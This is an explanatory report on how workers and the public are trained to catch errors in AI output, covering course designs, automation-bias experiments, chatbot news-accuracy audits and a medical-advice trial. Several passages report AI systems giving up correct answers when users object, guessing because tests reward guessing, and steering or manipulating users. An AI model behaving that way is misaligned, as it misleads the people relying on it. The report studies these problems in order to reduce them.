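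The other two are online courses. Civil Service Learning's *AI for All An introduction to AI* (2026) is the first part of a course for British civil servants, and Skills for Health's *Introducing GenAI in Healthcare* is a commercial module for health employers.

| Programme | Length | Audience | Limits and risks covered | Practice and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour framework | Left to course designers | Workers, students and job seekers | False but confident answers, answers that vary, gaps, faulty logic, over-reliance | Recommends hands-on tasks with feedback; sets no test |
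| NHS foundation list | Not set | All healthcare workers | Biased data, unexplained results, loss of skill, automation bias, rejection bias | Sets no exercises or test |
| Radiology syllabus | Left to teachers | Users, buyers, clinical advisers and developers | Non-human errors, biased data, sudden drops in performance, unreliable explanations, automation bias | Leaves the method to teachers |
| Civil service introduction | 15 minutes | All civil servants | The challenges of AI in the public sector | Reflection and examples; lists no test |
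| Commercial health module | 30 minutes | Healthcare staff | Safe use of tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, legal rules | Interactive scenarios and simulations |

The U.S. Department of Labor's framework gives the fullest account of what can go wrong with an LLM. The department wants workers to check facts against trusted sources and look for missing steps and faulty assumptions. It also recommends learning by doing, with feedback on AI output. But the only deliberately bad material it suggests is badly written prompts, which show learners how wording affects an answer, so a trainer could follow the whole framework without giving learners a wrong answer to find.

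The radiology syllabus is better at explaining where a particular kind of system fails. Performance can drop suddenly when a hospital changes its scanners or treats different patients, so Kitamura and colleagues want users to know whom to alert. They also warn about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the AI. These maps may be less reliable than explanations from a model designed to be explainable, which gives radiologists a reason not to treat a highlighted area as proof.

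The NHS list has a more modest aim, "awareness and familiarity, as opposed to understanding, skills and capabilities". Yet it ends with four skills, including weighing an AI prediction against other clinical information. The senior radiology residents did something close to this when they resisted wrong risk estimates. A course can't teach this skill through awareness alone, and the list doesn't include an exercise for it.

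Fifteen minutes leaves little time for practice. The civil service course does have a second part, and NHS Learning Hub's *Part 2* describes three short segments that include expert advice on common pitfalls. The Skills for Health module is described as going beyond awareness into decision-making, which sounds closer to practice, but it is unclear whether learners have to find errors in its scenarios. WorkPro's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Awareness*, another commercial module, covers hallucinations and is described as developing skills in reviewing AI output.

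### Measuring completion or confidence

Australia's federal government tests its staff's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice quizzes in its course *AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI* tells government agencies to monitor how many people finish their training. A quiz can show that an employee knows AI invents references, but lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell had been trained on exactly that problem and still filed documents containing invented references.

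The British campaign focused on confidence. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025) reported that only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work and promised to change that. Some of them probably had too little confidence and were missing out on a useful tool. But a course that raises people's confidence without improving their ability to spot errors may lead them to check less. This is one possible explanation for the results at BCG.

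Health Education England's *Developing healthcare workers' confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)* warns that low confidence can waste a useful technology and that misplaced confidence can harm patients. The right amount of confidence depends on how good the AI is at the task, so a trainer should compare people's confidence with how well they do in an exercise.

### Failures that the courses miss

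None of the five programmes' outlines or descriptions mentions that a chatbot may agree with a user who is wrong. The omission makes sense for radiology, where most software marks images rather than holding a conversation, but not for courses on ChatGPT or Copilot. The American framework even advises workers to keep refining an answer with follow-up prompts until it meets the standard they want. That is good advice for improving a draft letter but risky for a question of fact, because a model such as DeepSeek-V3 often dropped a right answer after a casual objection. Courses could show this with a short exercise in which learners ask a question with a known answer, object to the correct reply, and watch what happens.

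The American framework gives omissions some attention by telling workers to check that an answer is complete, but they need something to compare it with. Even then, they may miss omissions. People at Accenture who had the prompts but no highlighting overlooked most of what ChatGPT had left out. A course could teach people to list the points they need from a summary before reading it.

The American framework also explains that the same request can produce different answers, but it draws no practical lesson from this. An employee who gets a correct total from one trial on last month's invoices has learned very little about how the tool will do next month. She needs to run it many times on cases where she knows the answer.

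The NHS list and the radiology syllabus both include automation bias, and the NHS list adds rejection bias, the tendency to dismiss correct output. It makes sense to include both, since doctors make both mistakes. But psychologists studying automation found more than 20 years ago that learning about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

### Experiments on training people to supervise automation

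In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) had students monitor a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with help from an automated aid. Some received training about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong instructions from the aid, but not omission errors, in which they miss problems the aid doesn't flag. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error.

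The difference makes sense because a trained person can check a wrong instruction when the aid gives it. When the aid misses a problem, nothing prompts her to check, so she would have to keep watching all the other instruments. A warning to verify AI output may likewise help more with catching a false sentence in a summary than with noticing that something has been left out.

Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell tested professional airline crews for *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). They found no effect, even on commission errors, from training about automation bias or from on-screen prompts to verify the automation's information. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect, but its result gives little reason to rely on either remedy. The crews already had far more practice with cockpit automation than the students, so their habits may have been harder to change.

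*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, compared warning people about errors with also letting them experience some. Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check its diagnosis against other readings before acting. The researchers warned both groups that the aid might fail, but only one group saw it fail during training. Later, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

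Bahner and colleagues measured how much of the relevant information people checked before accepting a diagnosis. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more than those who had only heard about them, but still less than they needed to. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to check little. The experiment had few participants and gave each only one wrong diagnosis, so it is better evidence that practice increases checking than that practice prevents wrong decisions.

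This is still the most useful of the three experiments for someone designing an AI course, because it used a warning as the comparison. It suggests that courses could easily be improved by letting learners accept a wrong answer in a safe setting and then showing them the evidence they could have checked. It is uncertain whether the result transfers to LLMs, because the spacecraft's readings were few and clearly relevant, while a person checking a 40-page AI report must first decide which claims to look up.

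Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites the review for the narrower point that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. Training can still help. Bahner's participants checked too little even after encountering failures in training, but the training did reduce the problem.

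The review also covered complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system too little, especially when they have other work. It found that simple practice doesn't overcome this. One reason may be that a good system's outputs are almost all correct, so ordinary practice teaches people that checking is a waste of time. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people detected about a third of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. An office worker who has read 200 accurate AI summaries is in the constant-reliability situation.

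### What pilots practise in simulators

US rules require airline captains to return for simulator training or a flying check about every six months. An instructor can simulate an engine failure or false instrument readings and watch how the crew responds. A pilot who can describe the correct procedure but doesn't follow it will fail.

Some of this practice deals with wrong information. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand when they lose reliable airspeed readings.

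Even simulator practice can become too predictable. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well to a stall, wind shear or an engine failure presented as they had practised it, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same events came unexpectedly. An AI course has the same weakness if learners know that the next exercise contains an error.

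Airport security addresses this problem with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. An employer could similarly put a few known errors in AI drafts during ordinary work, as long as it removed them all before sending the documents out. Staff should know that the programme exists, but not which drafts contain planted errors. These errors would also make mistakes more frequent, which might weaken the prevalence effect but increase false rejections, so the employer would need to track false rejections too.

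Testing staff on documents with planted errors would cost more than showing them a 15-minute video, because someone has to write realistic errors and staff have to spend time checking the documents. That is probably not worthwhile for internal meeting notes, but missed errors in medical advice, court filings or welfare decisions are harmful enough to justify regular tests.

### Easy questions that current models still get wrong

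Trainers who want to explain where AI fails need current examples. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools such as web search.

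The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

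A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking the same question again can therefore show that a model's answer is unstable, but it gives false reassurance when the model repeats its mistake.

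People and models also had trouble with different kinds of questions. In testing, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The models averaged 98% on mathematical questions and 83% on visual ones. Because people and models were given different sets of questions, only the order can be compared, and it was reversed. An employee who rechecks the AI's sums but trusts its reading of a chart may be checking the work where the AI makes fewer mistakes.

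That is good news for human oversight of visual tasks, but it doesn't mean a reviewer should overrule a model whenever the two disagree. On the sample questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models.

About 40% of the models' wrong answers were nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element. Raters in the teaching-video experiment caught fewer small errors than large ones, so practice exercises should include small errors, such as a count of 11 where the answer is 12, as well as obvious nonsense.

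These error rates do not apply to ordinary office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had failed, which makes the exam harder for models than a random sample of easy tasks. The exam also provides little evidence about long reports or invented sources. It is mainly useful to trainers for showing that a model can solve a problem, even repeatedly, and still fail a close variant.

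### How lessons go out of date

The consultants at BCG learned in 2023 that GPT-4 was poor at reasoning. That warning was right for their task, but someone who still applied it to every model in December 2026 would distrust much correct work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 passed the strict test on 49.7% of the question groups and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed on 73.7%. Scores also vary with a model's settings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% at its highest level of reasoning effort and 74.3% at a low one, so a lesson about a named model can be wrong for a colleague who uses that model with different settings.

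The types of errors AI makes can also change, as they have in court filings, so a course that taught lawyers only to check that a case exists would now be too narrow.

The NHS list shows how quickly a curriculum can fall behind. Health Education England last reviewed it in April 2023 and set the next review for April 2024. The list covers algorithms, machine learning and AI predictions, but not LLMs or hallucinations, because it dates from a time when health workers mainly expected AI to analyse scans and predict risks. According to Digital Watch's *NHS England expands AI assistant rollout to more than 500,000 staff*, the health service planned to give Microsoft 365 Copilot to more than half a million people by October 2026 to draft documents and analyse data. A nurse who had learned everything on the list would know about automation bias but might not expect an AI-drafted discharge letter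 to contain an invented allergy.

Certificates can hide the fact that training has gone out of date. HMRC's *Introduction to AI* (2025), a digital badge for staff at Britain's tax authority, is marked "Does not expire". The badge records that someone finished the course, but managers shouldn't treat it as evidence of what that person knows about next year's tools.

The American framework calls for building courses from small units that trainers can replace as the tools change. This makes sense for examples and explanations, but some checking habits should last longer, such as opening the cited source, comparing a summary with the original, or writing down one's own answer before seeing the AI's. An employer could keep the same exercise for these habits and replace the planted errors with recent ones from its own work. Old errors would soon become too easy because the models no longer made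 them or everyone had learned the answers.

### Who gets training and how often people check

Short courses are reaching many people. Learning News reports a million course completions in a British government programme since June 2025, with some courses taking less than 20 minutes. One person can take several courses, so the number of people trained may be lower. The government wants to train 10 million workers by 2030. In Wales, NHS staff can finish a foundation course in under 30 minutes, according to Pharmacy Business. Australia announced in November 2025 that AI training would be compulsory for federal public servants, according to GovTech Review's *APS to receive mandatory AI training* (2025).

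Radiology has had longer to develop its courses. In *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology* (2021), Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert examined 100 training programmes from 2019 and the first half of 2020 and found that 80% were short, stand-alone sessions. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a 2026 review, found that most studies of such teaching still focused on basic concepts and awareness.

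Radiology trainees want more teaching about AI than they get. *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* cites a survey in which 83% of American radiology residents thought their training should include AI, but says little is taught. *Radiology AI training and assessment* adds that British trainees' access to AI tools depends on where they work. Trainees without the software cannot practise catching its errors, even if their lectures are good.

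The largest survey of how workers check AI output comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which sells advice on AI and helped pay for the survey. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of it. Only 47% of employees reported any AI training.

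The first figure may be less worrying than it sounds. Accepting a suggested email subject line without checking it is not reckless, and the survey does not show what share of outputs people checked. It also does not show that the untrained half made the mistakes. The answers date from around the start of 2025, before many of the current courses existed.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reports a survey of 319 people who described 936 examples of using generative AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. This is a correlation, and easy tasks may produce both confidence in the AI and little checking. Employers still have reason to ask whether a course raises people's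 confidence in the AI or in their own ability.

Both surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. They also miss the errors people never noticed, which matter most for judging a course. Measuring those requires planting known errors and checking which ones people miss.

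## Readers and chatbot users who have no training or duty to check

Most people who read AI output have never taken a course in checking it, and no employer or court requires them to check. A journalist may have reviewed AI output that appears in a newspaper, but when the output comes from a chatbot or a search engine, the reader is usually the only person who can catch a mistake.

### What a reporter knows that a reader does not

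Norway's largest newspaper, VG, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model offers suggestions for each one, such as a headline and search terms. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG checks these suggestions. A second model checks them first, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks what remains, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The second model may reject good suggestions and let bad ones through, so its rejection rate is not an error rate.

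At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, AI writes short versions of stories that reporters have finished. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter who wrote the story can check the short version in anything from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing one by hand takes three to five minutes. He estimates that about one in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses the main point. Nobody has measured the times. Two of the news organisations Trattner describes help fund his research centre, and he is preparing a grant application with a third.

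The reporter can check the summary quickly because she already knows what it should contain. If the AI summarises a story about a city budget and leaves out a school closure, the reporter who interviewed the parents will probably notice at once. A reader sees a smooth paragraph with nothing obviously wrong. To find out what was missing, she would have to read the whole article, which she hoped to avoid by reading the summary.

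In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, though the list credited them to real novelists such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a company that supplies ready-made sections to newspapers, and he admitted that he had not checked the titles. The Sun-Times newsroom had not produced the section. Searching any library catalogue would have exposed the fake books, but nobody did so before the paper went to press, and readers had good reason to think that somebody had.

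### How accurately chatbots answer questions about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of chatbots' news answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The researchers used questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not choose them to be difficult. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

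The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They rated each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant small mistakes that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant mistakes that could.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
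|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% often quoted in news reports includes sourcing problems as well as inaccurate answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants. Sourcing problems were more common and included links to pages that did not support the claim and answers with no sources. Gemini accounts for much of the 45%, and the average for the other three assistants is about 34%.

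Many of the factual errors were outdated information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming him as the current Pope. One Copilot answer that did this also gave the date of his death. Copilot's answer to the BBC about bird flu cited a 2006 article for the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

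The test may make the assistants look somewhat worse than they were in normal use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few people would type that, and it may have led to some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, so their journalists could still have been strict with all the assistants, even though hiding the names stopped them from favouring one over another.

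In answers rated by the BBC alone, the share with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. Developers have since replaced the models in the test, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 45% figure can't be assumed to hold for the assistants of December 2026. In its October 2025 press release, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results when it called for new rules on AI in July 2026.

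Chatbots did better in a newer British test, though some of the same faults appeared. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But some gave old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader in Scotland who gets the correct rule for England has little reason to suspect a problem.

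Readers who check individual facts can still miss what is wrong with an answer. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still support conspiracy theories through poor context and judgment.

### Summaries above search results, and the links that people don't open

The EBU's test left out AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, because Google often did not show them for current news questions. People see these summaries without choosing to consult an AI, so they may be less prepared for mistakes than people who open a chatbot.

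In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots and search engines with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

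This is useful evidence about propaganda, but it does not give an error rate for search summaries in general. For someone who asks when a tax return is due, the risk is instead that the summary draws on last year's page. To measure that risk, researchers would need a sample of ordinary searches and a checked answer to each.

Links are supposed to let readers check for themselves, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). The figure is self-reported, and people who click on some links probably ignore many others. Ignoring them is reasonable for a trivial question.

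Opening the link would have exposed several of the errors the EBU found. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about a Finnish broadcaster as one source for its claim that Francis was Pope, and the bird flu article was dated 2006. Links help less when the source is out of date, or when the answer omits something the reader doesn't know to look for.

More people now read AI output with no training or duty to check it. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, 7% of people used chatbots for news in 2025 and, as Advanced Television reports, 10% did in 2026. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

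### Members of the public who asked chatbots for medical advice

A chatbot's user may not reach the right answer even when the chatbot can produce it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, led from Oxford and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind.

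The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

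| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Listed in the user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a chatbot, which implies that the control group named one a little under half the time. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases. People with a chatbot were right in fewer than 44.2%, and the control group did about as well as they did.

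Some of the loss occurred because users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only partial information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, but the chatbots often answered using only the information they had been given.

In roughly half of the conversations where the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer left it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

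The chatbots also made mistakes that no user could have been expected to spot. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Their results give some reason for doubt, because the models they tested already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time. A newer model could still help a lot if it asked better questions and made its main recommendation harder to miss. The researchers also replaced the human participants with LLMs playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases,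 far more often than the real people did, so a developer who tested only with them would have missed much of the problem.

A more recent experiment outside medicine, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, shows how readily people give up their own judgment. The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions they asked. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and admitted that they did not know 44% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 9% and 3%, and paying people for good answers raised them only to 16% and 8%. The experiment does not show how much harm everyday assistants do, because they are right far more often than this model was. But some participants who would have been right on their own gave wrong answers after asking the AI.

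### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Most of the public gets a disclaimer rather than the training course an employee might get. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the effects of such warnings. It distinguishes between scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), attempted verification, successful verification and reliance (whether the answer affects what the person does).

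Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot about refunds. A disclaimer may make her doubt the answer, but she may be in too much of a hurry to check it. If she does look up the refund policy, she may misread it. Even if she reads it correctly, she may prefer the chatbot's version because it is what she hoped for. The disclaimer can only make her doubt the answer. It doesn't help her check the policy, understand it or accept it.

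Researchers seldom measure the steps separately. All 18 studies in the review's main table looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at scepticism. So when a warning does not change what people do, it is often unclear whether they ignored it, did not bother to check, or checked and found nothing.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. When Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information, people trusted AI less in general, but a specific piece of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before.

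Stronger warnings can make people more cautious about AI advice without helping them judge it better. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from an LLM on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tried a disclaimer that stayed on screen, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice or wrongly rejecting it.

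Remedies that make checking easier seem to work better. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, whereas an explanation alone made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where a particular AI system tended to fail, and people became better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task. A chatbot could similarly warn users who ask about benefits that the rates it gives are often out of date. The evidence for such targeted warnings is still limited.

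### Lessons for pupils and adults

Three experiments tested lessons instead of warnings. The lessons lasted from four minutes to two hours, and the researchers defined success differently.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well, with screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) that they could use or replace with another. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

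Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, a statistically significant difference. The longer text seems to have made pupils more suspicious but no better at spotting errors.

The study was too small to rule out a benefit from such a lesson. Its results are compatible with any effect on the acceptance of wrong answers from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The text may also have been a poor lesson. Pupils who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance, though on simulated AI systems rather than an LLM.

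A longer lesson with practice had better results at a French school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) taught 13- to 15-year-olds how LLMs work and fail in a two-hour workshop. The pupils also practised judging whether a prompt suited a task and whether the answer was good enough. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information. They compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

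Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers scored modestly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

One can calculate something like a catch rate and a false rejection rate for both experiments. The bad suggestions were wrong answers in Estonia and weak prompts in France.

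| Pupils | Rejected bad suggestions | Rejected good suggestions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, no lesson | 44.1% | 19.1% | 25.0 points |
| Estonia, short text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 14.5 points |
| France, no workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 12.5 points |
| France, workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 22.9 points |

The gap narrowed after the short text and widened after the workshop. This fits the idea that practice improves judgment more than reading does, but either change could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues also had to work around the school timetable, so they could not assign pupils to the workshop at random, and one group of classes may already have been better at science.

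The French study did not test whether pupils checked answers against an outside source. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question can fill a gap in an answer, but is a poor way to find a false statement. The workshop taught pupils a useful skill, getting better answers from a chatbot, but they would need a different lesson to learn when to consult another source.

The third experiment studied persuasion in adults. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 Americans played the part of an LLM in training. They predicted the next word, imitated model answers, picked the responses that people would prefer, and saw how an LLM can learn to manipulate. Another 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular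 hotel.

The role-players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by the chatbot than the people who watched the video. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the role-players would have been. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

People can resist persuasion without catching errors, and resistance is not always good. The role-players were also less likely to give to the charity, Save the Children, although donating would not have been a mistake. They may have distinguished between the requests. Role-players who gave to the charity gave more on average than donors who had watched the video ($71.81 compared with $62.54), while those who gave in to the baseless request paid less ($43.18 compared with $60.82). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they are weak evidence. The experiment also took place immediately after the lesson,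 which people may forget within weeks.

### How far the public is really worse off than professionals

Professionals have training that the public lacks, but they also have legal databases, test results and colleagues to consult, as well as duties and penalties that give them a reason to check. If they catch more AI errors than the public does, any of these could be the cause. None of the experiments gave professionals and lay people the same wrong answers with the same sources and the same time to check.

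The available catch rates for untrained users and professionals overlap. Estonian pupils who had no lesson rejected 44% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Raters with teaching experience caught 44% of the planted errors in scores for teaching videos, and inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time when the software was wrong. The tasks differ too much to rank the groups, but these figures don't support the idea that professionals are far better at catching errors.

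Knowledge of the subject may matter more to how much people benefit from correct advice. Trained doctors in Lahore scored 27.5 points higher with GPT-4o than without it, while members of the public who used the same model gained nothing. The doctors knew which findings mattered and could judge which of several diagnoses fitted. They had also taken an AI course, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to medical knowledge.

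Many chatbot errors do the public little harm. Someone who looks for a novel that a chatbot invented will learn at the bookshop that it doesn't exist, and someone who thinks Francis is still Pope will soon hear otherwise. If a chatbot wrongly sends a person to the doctor, the doctor can correct the mistake. The dangerous errors are those that keep a person away from anyone who could correct them, such as the advice to lie down in a dark room. When people represent themselves in court, the judge or their opponent can catch a false citation, but by then it may already have lost them the case.

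A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still be better than what people would otherwise use. In the NPR and NewsGuard test, someone who used a search engine instead would have been more likely to see the propaganda unchallenged. In the Oxford medical trial, chatbots were no improvement, though most people in the control group also chose the wrong course of action.

### The case for making answers more reliable

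A reporter who spends two minutes correcting a summary corrects it for all of the paper's readers. If a million people each spent two minutes checking an AI answer, they would spend more than 33,000 hours in total, and many would still miss the error. This is the main argument for asking developers to reduce errors rather than asking everyone to check for them. Fewer errors would also help people who cannot check because they lack the time, the language or the background knowledge.

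The EBU takes this view. It wants developers to cut errors first and to publish their results for each language and country, and it gives audience education a smaller role. Its members have an interest here, since they also want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, but the argument does not depend on that.

Chatbots could make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. The assistants in the EBU's test refused only 0.5% of questions. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that the share of news questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard saw this as one reason they gave more false answers. OpenAI researchers have suggested that models guess because the usual tests reward a lucky guess more than admitting uncertainty. A chatbot that said "I don't know" more often would mislead fewer people, but it would also withhold some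 correct answers, much as an over-suspicious reviewer rejects them.

Greater accuracy would not solve everything. The models in the Oxford trial were already good at naming conditions, but their users still did badly. Fewer errors might also lead people to check less, so that the remaining ones did more damage. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should make measuring and reducing over-reliance a central aim. Some causes lie with users, such as a lack of time. Developers control others, including confident or flattering language and screens that don't show how certain the system is.

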